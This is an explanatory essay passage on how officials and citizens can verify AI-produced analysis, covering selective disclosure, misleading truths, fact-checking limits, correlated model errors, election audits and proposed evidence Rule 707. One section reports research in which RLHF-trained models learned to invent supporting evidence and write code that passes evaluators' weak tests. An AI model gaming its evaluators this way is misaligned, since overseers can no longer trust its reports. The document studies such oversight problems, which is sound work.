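The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a reader can sometimes get the whole truth from someone who would rather hide part of it. He considered a seller who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can verify whatever the seller reveals.

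In the invented pilot, suppose the official knows that there were ten towns and that the author wants the limit to look as good as possible. An author with ten successes will show all ten, so a report with fewer means that at least one town failed. An author with nine successes will therefore show all nine, to avoid seeming to have only eight. The same reasoning, which economists call unravelling, applies to eight, seven and so on, until every author shows every success. The official can then read a report of three successes as three out of ten, without seeing data from the other seven towns.

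In 1986, Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between senders can protect less sophisticated readers. An opponent of the speed limit would name the seven other towns, so the official would not need to infer anything from the author's silence. But this only works if somebody knows the missing facts and wants to reveal them. A firm that sells speed cameras and one that sells road signs may disagree about the limit, but neither has a reason to mention that better street lighting would save more lives.

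Unravelling also fails when the reader does not know what the sender could have shown. Suppose the official thinks the pilot was equally likely to have had three towns or ten. An author who ran only three cannot prove that there were no others. An author with four, five or six successes out of ten will then show only three, because showing more would reveal that there were ten towns. An official who reasons this through should treat a report of three successes as evidence of about 1.4 to 1 against the policy. That is much too lenient if only three towns out of ten succeeded. It is also unfair to an honest author whose pilot had only three towns, all successful, which is evidence of 4 to 1 in favour.

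Facts can also be left out for innocent reasons, such as confidentiality or the cost of collecting more data. An AI system's answer leaves out almost everything the system could have mentioned, so a reader cannot assume the worst about every missing fact. She may not even know which conclusion the system favours, if any.

### What people conclude from misleading truths

Real readers are often much less suspicious than Milgrom's. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students play the owner of a plot of land worth $36–44 million for housing but over $60 million for commercial development. Each negotiated face to face with a buyer who planned to develop the land commercially. The buyers secretly worked for the researchers, who prompted the students to ask about these plans. Some buyers admitted them, others lied, and the rest paltered, for example by replying that they had only ever developed residential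 property.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the last two rows were small enough to be due to chance. Asking the right question did not protect the sellers, because they accepted a reply that did not answer it. An official who asks an AI system whether deaths rose in any pilot town should therefore insist on a yes or no before she reads the explanation.

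Misleading truths also tempt people who would hesitate to lie. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When they could either be honest or give a true but misleading reply about how well it ran, 71% chose to mislead the buyer. Only 55% did so when they had to choose between honesty and a lie, even though the lie gave them a better chance of a sale.

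Other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the five researchers, have faced allegations of data manipulation, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors on this paper state in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* that she helped collect data only for its survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. The two experiments described here do not rely on that survey.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) examined a much larger case, the effect of Facebook links on Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of each of 13,206 links that many people saw in the first three months of 2021, and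 multiplied each predicted effect by the link's number of views.

Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation did more harm per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The most-viewed link, a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

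The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people probably saw only the headline, which didn't give the baseline death rate. If ten million healthy adults each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in a given year, about 380 of them will die in any two weeks, whether or not they have just had a vaccine.

The 46-fold figure is a prediction of people's intentions, extrapolated from 130 headlines. Unflagged stories are not necessarily misleading, and some of these may have reported real risks fairly. The estimate is still a good reason to doubt that removing false statements removes most false impressions.

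### Propaganda made of real studies

The tobacco industry used selective disclosure for decades. In 1954, its research committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to find out how well such a campaign can work without fraud.

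In the model, an old treatment succeeds half the time and a new one slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Scientists test the new treatment, share their results and update their beliefs. Policy makers start out doubtful about it and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results that make the new treatment look worse than the old one. By chance, about 26% of studies with ten patients will make it look worse, compared with fewer than 0.1% of studies with 1,000 patients.

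In many runs, the scientists correctly settled on the new treatment while the policy makers became almost certain that the old one was better. Large studies, large effects and listening to more scientists protected the policy makers. But adding scientists often made matters worse if they still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from.

A propagandist who ran their own studies did best by making each one as small as possible. With 1,000 patients and one patient per study, they could publish about 450 failures and none of the successes. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reported one study from each side slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment.

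The policy makers in this model take each result at face value and never ask why the propagandist chose it. They also count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained. Real officials are probably less naive than these policy makers and less suspicious than Milgrom's readers. An AI system that searches thousands of papers for a ministry has at least as many results to choose from as the propagandist does, so the official should ask how it selected the ones it cites.

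### AI systems as persuaders and as fact-checkers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines what makes AI systems persuasive. In the study, 19 AI models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Of eight strategies, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

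An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims accurate. The more persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

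Fact-checking would therefore catch many errors but probably leave much of the persuasive effect intact. The remaining effect is not necessarily bad, because people may change their minds after learning something true and relevant. However, the researchers had assigned each position in advance, which gave the models a strong reason to leave out facts that favoured the other side. The study measured how far opinions moved, not whether participants ended up better informed.

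AI fact-checkers are also poor at noticing when true facts add up to a false account. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduced MontageLie, a test built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. An AI model split each summary into events, shuffled them and wrote a smooth new story that presented the events as happening in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

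The researchers measured how often a checker rated the correct summary above a rearranged one. Guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and verifies each one separately, scored 50.5% using GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, the best result of any existing checker. Its score fell from 68.8% for heavily shuffled stories to 58.6% for those with only a few events out of place.

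These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But the method is also partly at fault, because FactScore drops the order of events, one of the relations easily lost when a text is split. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that verified the order of events as well as the events themselves, and it did better than the other methods that split the text. An official can check the order too by adding the dates to her list of sub-claims. That would expose a fall in Norvik's deaths that began before the new limit, but it wouldn't reveal the seven missing towns.

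AI agents that read on people's behalf may also be misled by true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies feeds of true posts that lead such agents to accept a false conclusion.

### Counter-measures and their limits

Before the system starts work, the ministry can list what the answer must report. For the pilot, the list would include every participating town, deaths in each of the five years before the change and every year since, injuries, journey times, and any measure that a town failed to collect. The official can then easily spot an empty row and knows what the system could have shown, which is what the sceptical reader in Milgrom's theory needs. A complete run log serves the same purpose for statistical analyses. But a list covers only what its writers thought of, so a system could fill in every row and still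 not mention that the pilot towns had also hired more traffic police. An opponent of the policy should therefore help write the list, as with the list of premises behind a conclusion.

An adversary can look for omissions not on the list. The official could ask a political opponent, or an AI system from another developer, which true and relevant fact would do most to change her mind. This borrows the idea behind AI debate, except that the adversary attacks what the answer leaves out. The question has to be narrow because any critic can list many trivial omissions. An adversary without access to the pilot records may find nothing. The adversary's reply can also be selective, so the official should let whoever gave the original answer respond to it.

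The most direct approach is to test what readers come to believe. Rand advises journalists to ask whether a headline is likely to cause inaccurate perceptions as well as whether it is false. A ministry could measure this by giving the AI system's report to one randomly chosen group of officials and the full table of pilot results to another, then asking both groups in how many of the ten towns deaths fell. If the group that read the report does much worse, the report is misleading, even if every sentence is true. The second group is needed because some readers will misunderstand any document. A gap as large as the 92% to 8% gap in the land negotiation would be obvious with ten readers in each group, but reliably telling 60% correct answers from 50% takes nearly 400 in each.

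Such a test works only for questions whose answers the testers already know, so it cannot expose an omission that nobody has discovered. It is also too slow for everyday advice. A ministry could instead test a system on past cases with complete records and see how often its summaries mislead people. The results would be useful evidence, though the system might summarise a new, more contested case differently.

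Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a "pedantic mode" for AI systems, in which even individual statements avoid being ambiguously misleading. An evaluator would list every claim a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the system, including implied ones, check each against sources, and deduct points for any that were false. A careful reader of "we have only ever developed residential property" would wrongly conclude that the buyer planned to build homes, so the reply would fail.

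Forethought describes this as a sketch, and nobody has yet shown how well it works. People may disagree about what a careful reader would conclude, and an AI evaluator could miss the same implications as the system it tests. The mode will probably be better at catching paltering than omission. "Deaths fell in three pilot towns" fails only if the evaluator decides that readers will assume there were no others. A system could avoid that penalty by writing "at least three", which is precise and true, but the official would still not know about the other seven.

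## Who does the checking, and what it gives people who cannot check

The official in the invented speed-limit case has so far been careful, good with numbers and free to spend weeks on one recommendation. Many real checkers are in a hurry, rely on AI systems themselves or owe their jobs to whoever produced the answer. Most citizens will never check anything, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who say they have checked.

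### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and training then favours outputs that this model scores highly. A system can raise its score by being right more often or by looking right more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these happened with two small models, now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs.

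Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After the models' training, the share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share of outputs that were correct barely rose. In one version of the question-answering test, they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

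The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. The researchers had made this second result likely by basing the model's reward on only the two simplest tests of each program. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. More time would probably have helped the evaluators too. Still, nobody had told either model to mislead anyone. If a developer trains a system on a ministry's approvals, and the ministry always runs the same few checks, the system may learn to pass those checks without becoming more accurate. The official should therefore change some of her checks between reports.

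### Giving the checker an AI assistant

An assistant can make a hurried checker more accurate, but how much it helps depends on what it shows her. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked paid online workers whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with web search was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the workers. Leaving those sentences to the workers and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

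The researchers then gave each group of workers a different kind of help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages made the workers more accurate where the AI's verdict was right, and did not make them measurably less accurate where it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it too often when it was wrong, which cancelled out most of the benefit. With quotations alone, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%.

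This advantage disappeared in a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice and got 82.7% right without help. Quotations made no measurable difference, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made the workers less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with newer models and a wider range of tasks, including judging whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The study collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%, but the committees and the model often failed on different items. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have scored 78.0%.

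Committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet did about as well overall as committees without help. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, only 20.6% of the committees that saw its answers were right, compared with 36.7% of those without help. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The researchers also tried many automatic ways of choosing between the human answer and the AI's. On average, these did slightly worse than always using whichever source was better overall.

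A ministry that measured only its checkers' average accuracy would miss this loss, even though it employs them to catch the AI's errors. It could separately measure their accuracy on answers it knows are wrong. It could also have the official write down her own verdict before she sees the assistant's. Jain and colleagues report that this has reduced over-reliance in earlier research.

### Shared blind spots

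Suppose the ministry replaces its official with five AI checkers, each of which catches an error half the time. If they err independently, the chance that all five miss the same error is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

Now suppose that 20% of errors fall into a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken fact from the same websites. They still catch each of the other errors half the time. The chance that all five miss an error is then

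0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ = 0.225

A sixth checker with the same blind spot would lower the share of errors that go undetected only from 22.5% to about 21%, but one who catches half of all errors, including half of those in the blind spot, would lower it to about 11%.

AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. The best systems may therefore be the least independent of one another.

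Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

Consulting more models does not necessarily give a more reliable answer. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that model's answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

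Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, since a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as AI systems. But people seem to make somewhat different mistakes from AI systems. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. If the ministry already has five AI checkers, it should probably add a person, or a comparison with its own register, before it buys a sixth.

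### What a novice can learn about experts who use AI

A citizen who reads that an expert has approved the speed-limit report has to judge the expert. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts is unavoidable and often rational. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or judged every part of it. In his view, someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else does.

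AI can break this chain of trust. If a citizen trusts a professor, and the professor trusts an AI system's analysis that nobody has examined, the chain may not end with a person who has the evidence. The analysis may still be right, but the professor's approval gives the citizen little reason to believe it beyond the system's own reliability.

Goldman's 2001 paper lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between rival experts. All five become harder to interpret when the experts use AI.

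| Goldman's source of evidence | How a novice can use it | What changes when the experts use AI |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See who answers objections quickly and well | An AI system can write a fluent reply for either side |
| Agreement from other experts | Count who supports each side | Experts who asked the same model may share its errors |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Look up degrees, posts and reviews | A professor's title shows that she could have checked the AI's work, but not that she did |
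| Interests and biases | Find out who pays the expert | The instructions that the expert gave the AI system usually stay private |
| Track record | Compare past claims with what happened | The record may date from before the expert used AI |

Goldman doubted that the number of people who agree on a claim is, by itself, much evidence for it. If a guru's followers accept whatever he says, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Likewise, ten experts who repeat one model's answer add no evidence for it.

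Track records are the best evidence for people who can't check an expert's work themselves. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A novice can't follow the calculation, but she can look at the sky on the right day. She can also judge an expert who uses AI by whether past predictions came true, if she counts only those the expert made with a similar system and on similar questions.

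Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), argued that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can assess scientists well enough to decide whom to believe. In her method, a citizen asks whether the scientists are experts in the relevant field, honest, and epistemically responsible, meaning they submit their work to peer review and respond to criticism. The citizen then checks whether the scientists who pass these tests agree. Anderson applied the method to climate change, where it gives a clear answer.

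Her test of honesty needs some adjustment. An invented reference once suggested fraud, but it may now mean only that a consultant didn't read an AI system's draft. It is still good evidence of irresponsibility. Peer review also means less if the reviewers pass the manuscript to an AI system, and a consensus means less if its members all used similar models. The criterion AI affects least is how someone responds to criticism. A citizen can see whether a ministry corrects an error or keeps repeating the claim, whether a person or an AI system made the mistake.

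She can also ask the expert which parts of the analysis he checked himself and how. An expert who can name the tables he opened and the code he ran gives her more information for judging his check than one who says only that he reviewed the report carefully. A judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence could ask the same question.

### When "anyone can check" is a reason for trust

Trust is warranted when it is held for reasons that make the source likely to be right. Publishing data, code or a formal proof can give such a reason even to people who can't read them, but only if someone would probably have exposed a serious error.

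Checking protects people who cannot check for themselves only if someone competent actually does it. The Erdős problems website, for example, includes AI-written proofs that no expert has vouched for, and publication alone is little reason to believe them. The checker must also have a reason to report failure. A rival company or an opposition party has one, while an employee who could lose her job has a reason to keep quiet. People in a position to act must then listen, because an unread error report protects nobody. Finally, the producer of the work must not choose the checkers, because it could hire lenient ones, or hire ten and publish only the three most favourable reviews.

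Christopher Rudge's criticism of the Deloitte report met all these conditions. He knew the field, the report had attributed invented work to his colleagues, a national newspaper published his findings, and Deloitte had not chosen him. But nobody had arranged his check, and a report on a subject with fewer specialists might have gone unchallenged.

An invented calculation shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a published analysis contains a serious error. There is a 90% chance that someone competent checks it, an 80% chance that this person finds the error, a 90% chance that she reports it, and a 90% chance that the public hears of it. The chance that an error would come to light is

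0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58

If nobody has reported an error after a reasonable time, a citizen who can't read the code can lower her estimated chance of an error from 20% to about 9%. But if there was only a 5% chance that anyone would check, she should lower it only to 19.5%. A citizen who doesn't know whether anyone has looked should therefore barely change her estimate when a ministry says that its code is public.

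People also disagree about whom to trust. Lukas Finnveden proposes in an essay for Forethought that as many people as possible have some technically capable institution they can trust to verify claims about an AI system. Institutions with different political affiliations could examine the same system. Alternatively, each side could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems reach the same conclusions.

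Political rivals make good checkers because they have a reason to expose each other's errors. An opposition supporter who distrusts the ministry may accept its figures once her own party's analysts have failed to find a mistake. But both parties can have a reason to stay silent, for example about a programme they both voted for. Agreement between their AI systems is also weaker evidence than it appears, even if the systems were trained separately. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a left-wing party's system and a right-wing party's system could agree because of shared training data.

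### Citations that nobody opens

An answer that looks checkable is more persuasive, even if no one checks it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, while others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

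Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. When they did check random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). Even a glance at the address may have removed the unearned trust, but people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

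In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. Some participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment did notice the random links, which may be because those links often pointed to a plainly unrelated subject.

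People rarely open such links outside experiments either. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and the pages with summaries answered different kinds of questions from the pages without them, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

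One careful reader in a hundred could protect the other ninety-nine if she could warn them. A newspaper can print a correction for all its readers, but a chatbot may write a new answer for each user, so when one user finds a false citation, the correction usually reaches no one else. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also points out that a cited document need not have influenced the sentence it accompanies, so a citation may not show where a claim came from.

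### Election audits as a public check

Elections have a procedure that protects people who will never check anything. Officials count most ballots with software that few voters could understand and that losing candidates have good reason to suspect. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a way to avoid trusting the software. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

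A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test because there is nothing to compare the memory with. The machine passes if it also prints a paper record that each voter can read before leaving. If the law lets officials count the paper when the machine turns out to be wrong, they can correct the result without holding a new election. Rivest and Wack call this property strong software independence.

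They doubted that testing the software could replace the paper. In one election, officials expected a system to hold 10,000 votes, but it held only 3,000. The system lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. A similar concern about voting computers led to a German court judgment in 2009.

Paper ballots are useful only if somebody looks at them. A risk-limiting audit is a procedure for examining enough ballots to be confident that the reported winner won. Suppose 64,000 people vote in a city, and the count gives one of two candidates 54% and the other 46%. The city sets a risk limit of 10%, which means that if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at most a 10% chance of failing to correct the result.

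Officials first confirm that they have kept all the paper safely. They also need a ballot manifest, a list of every container and the number of ballots in it. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) stresses that officials must compile the manifest without relying on the voting software. Otherwise, faulty software could hide ballots from the audit.

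They then choose ballots at random, for example by rolling dice in public to produce a starting number, or seed, for a published selection program. Anyone can rerun the program to confirm which ballots it selected. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) adds that observers must be able to see every ballot in the sample and judge for themselves how the voter marked it.

In a ballot-polling audit, officials read the selected ballots and keep a score that starts at 1. For each ballot for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 0.54/0.5, or 1.08. For each ballot for the loser, they multiply it by 0.46/0.5, or 0.92. They stop when the score reaches 10. If the vote was really a tie, a random ballot multiplies the score by 1 on average, so the chance that the score ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. The chance is even smaller if the reported winner lost.

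If the score stays below 10, officials draw more ballots. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that this rule matters more than the size of the first sample. The audit continues until the evidence is strong enough or officials have counted every ballot by hand. A full hand count replaces the reported result.

Lindeman and Stark (2012) also describe comparison audits, in which people check the machine's own records against the paper ballots. People need to check far fewer ballots if the machine kept a record of each one. doc.surf's *Risk limiting audit* gives these averages for the city's 64,000 ballots, with an 8-point margin, a 10% risk limit and batches of 500 ballots.

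| Type of audit | What people examine | Ballots needed on average | If the margin were half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot comparison | Single ballots against the machine's record of each | 80 | About twice as many |
| Ballot polling | Single ballots, without machine records | 700 | About four times as many |
| Batch comparison | Whole batches against the machine's subtotals | 13,000 | About twice as many |

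Auditing a close election can require a very large sample of ballots. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates how many ballots an audit of the 2016 US presidential election would have needed for a 90% chance of finishing in the first round. An established method would have needed 1,520 ballots in Iowa, where the margin was 10.1%, and 96,608 in Florida, where it was 1.2%. The paper's newer method would have needed about half as many in each state. Most statewide results are not as close as Florida's. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) estimates that, if the reported margins were right, a 1% sample of ballots would almost certainly have confirmed the result in 42 states at a 5% risk limit.

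A voter who doesn't understand the statistics still has good reason to trust an audited result. Most people can read a marked ballot, so competent checkers are easy to find. The losing party has a strong reason to report a discrepancy, the procedure requires officials to respond by counting more ballots, and neither the software company nor the winner chooses which ballots to examine. But an audit can't repair a paper record that is incomplete or that voters never looked at before they left.

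### What AI analysis lacks

The ministry could copy several parts of this procedure. It could draw its sample of claims with a public seed, admit observers from the opposition, and commit in advance to checking more claims whenever it finds an error. It could also keep its own casualty register and speed measurements, so that it could catch errors in the AI system's copy of the data.

Other parts of the audit have no counterpart in checking an AI report. The paper ballots record what the audit is trying to establish. A casualty register likewise records the number of deaths, but no document records how many deaths a lower limit would prevent. An AI report also has no manifest. The official can list every claim it makes, but nobody can list every relevant fact it might have left out, and a random sample of its claims will never include the seven missing pilot towns.

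Ballots also count equally, so the margin shows how many would have to be wrong to change the winner. The official can't use the proportion of correct claims to judge whether the recommendation is right, because a single error in the exponent could reverse it.

Finally, election officials who remain in doubt can count every ballot, and the law treats that count as final. If the official keeps checking the speed-limit report, she may find that two road-safety specialists disagree about the exponent, with no equivalent of a full count to settle it. The ministry can set a risk limit for errors in copying figures from the register, because the register serves the same purpose as paper ballots, but a risk limit for the whole recommendation would be misleading.

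### When trust becomes hard to withdraw

As AI answers multiply, many citizens will probably ask another AI tool which of them to believe. Forethought describes two ways this could lead to trust lock-in, where misplaced early trust perpetuates itself. Somebody with a political agenda could present a biased tool as neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will arrive first and that its developer, for commercial reasons, will let it praise itself and disparage its rivals. People who use it to judge other tools would then be unlikely to discover a better one.

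Forethought offers no measurements to support this prediction. People have abandoned dominant search engines and social networks before, but the experiments with citations suggest that people trust without looking for evidence. Users who rarely open a link will be slow to notice that a tool has become less accurate.

Forethought recommends open tools that outsiders can inspect, with records that people could use to settle disputes about which tools to trust. It also suggests that organisations with little money but good incentives publish evaluations of other people's tools, which would cost less than building their own. Delaying the first tools would not necessarily help, since some tool will be first whenever they arrive.

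A ministry can at least make it easier to change its mind about which AI system to use. If it keeps its data, past questions and known answers in a form that any system can read, it can give the old questions to a new system and compare the results. If those records exist only inside one company's product, the ministry will have to rely on that company to tell it whether a competitor is better.

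## Using court rules on expert evidence as a standard for AI claims

A ministry that cannot judge an AI system's report is much like a jury listening to a toxicologist. Courts have long had to decide whether non-experts should hear claims they cannot assess. US law is the most useful example for AI because judges must consider both who is presenting a method and how well it has worked.

### From general acceptance to testing

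At James Frye's 1922 murder trial in Washington, his lawyers wanted to call a psychologist who had given him an early lie-detector test. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923) because the test had not gained general acceptance in its field. This general acceptance rule is easy for a judge to apply, but it keeps out sound methods that are new and lets in unsound ones that everyone in a small profession believes in.

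The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether a method was reliable. The court suggested asking whether anyone had tested it, whether it had passed peer review, how often it was wrong, what standards controlled its use, and whether specialists accepted it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory to be falsifiable and suspected that some other judges would not either.

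Two later cases extended the judge's role. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with huge doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert blamed a defect for a burst tyre after inspecting the tyre by sight and touch. The Court ruled that judges must screen all expert testimony, including non-scientific testimony.

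Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires an expert's testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. The Supreme Court had set that standard of proof in 1987. But according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, many courts and litigants treated the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. Some states still use the Frye test instead.

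### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who uses an AI system, but it does not clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. In a summary reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended seeking public comment on a new Rule 707. Under the draft, a court could admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule applied only where Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

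The judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Many critics objected to the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) argued that the phrase, read literally, covers any computer printout. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics worried that only wealthy parties could afford the experts needed to satisfy the rule.

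The committee also heard conflicting views on whether the problem exists. The Department of Justice, which cast the only vote against publishing the draft, said the problem had not yet appeared in court. In a packet of testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported finding no case in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI evidence without experts. She distinguished software that only copies a phone's contents from AI that infers relationships between the people in the phone's messages. The witness's search is weak evidence against her, because judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody challenged.

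The committee's revised draft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note advises judges to reject most output from a process that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it has a low error rate.

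In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish this version of Rule 707 until it had heard from technologists and lawyers. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they met in Boston on 15 October, where panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The rule is therefore still a draft. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

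Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which excludes many statements made outside court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks that rule probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

### Judges who did not understand error rates

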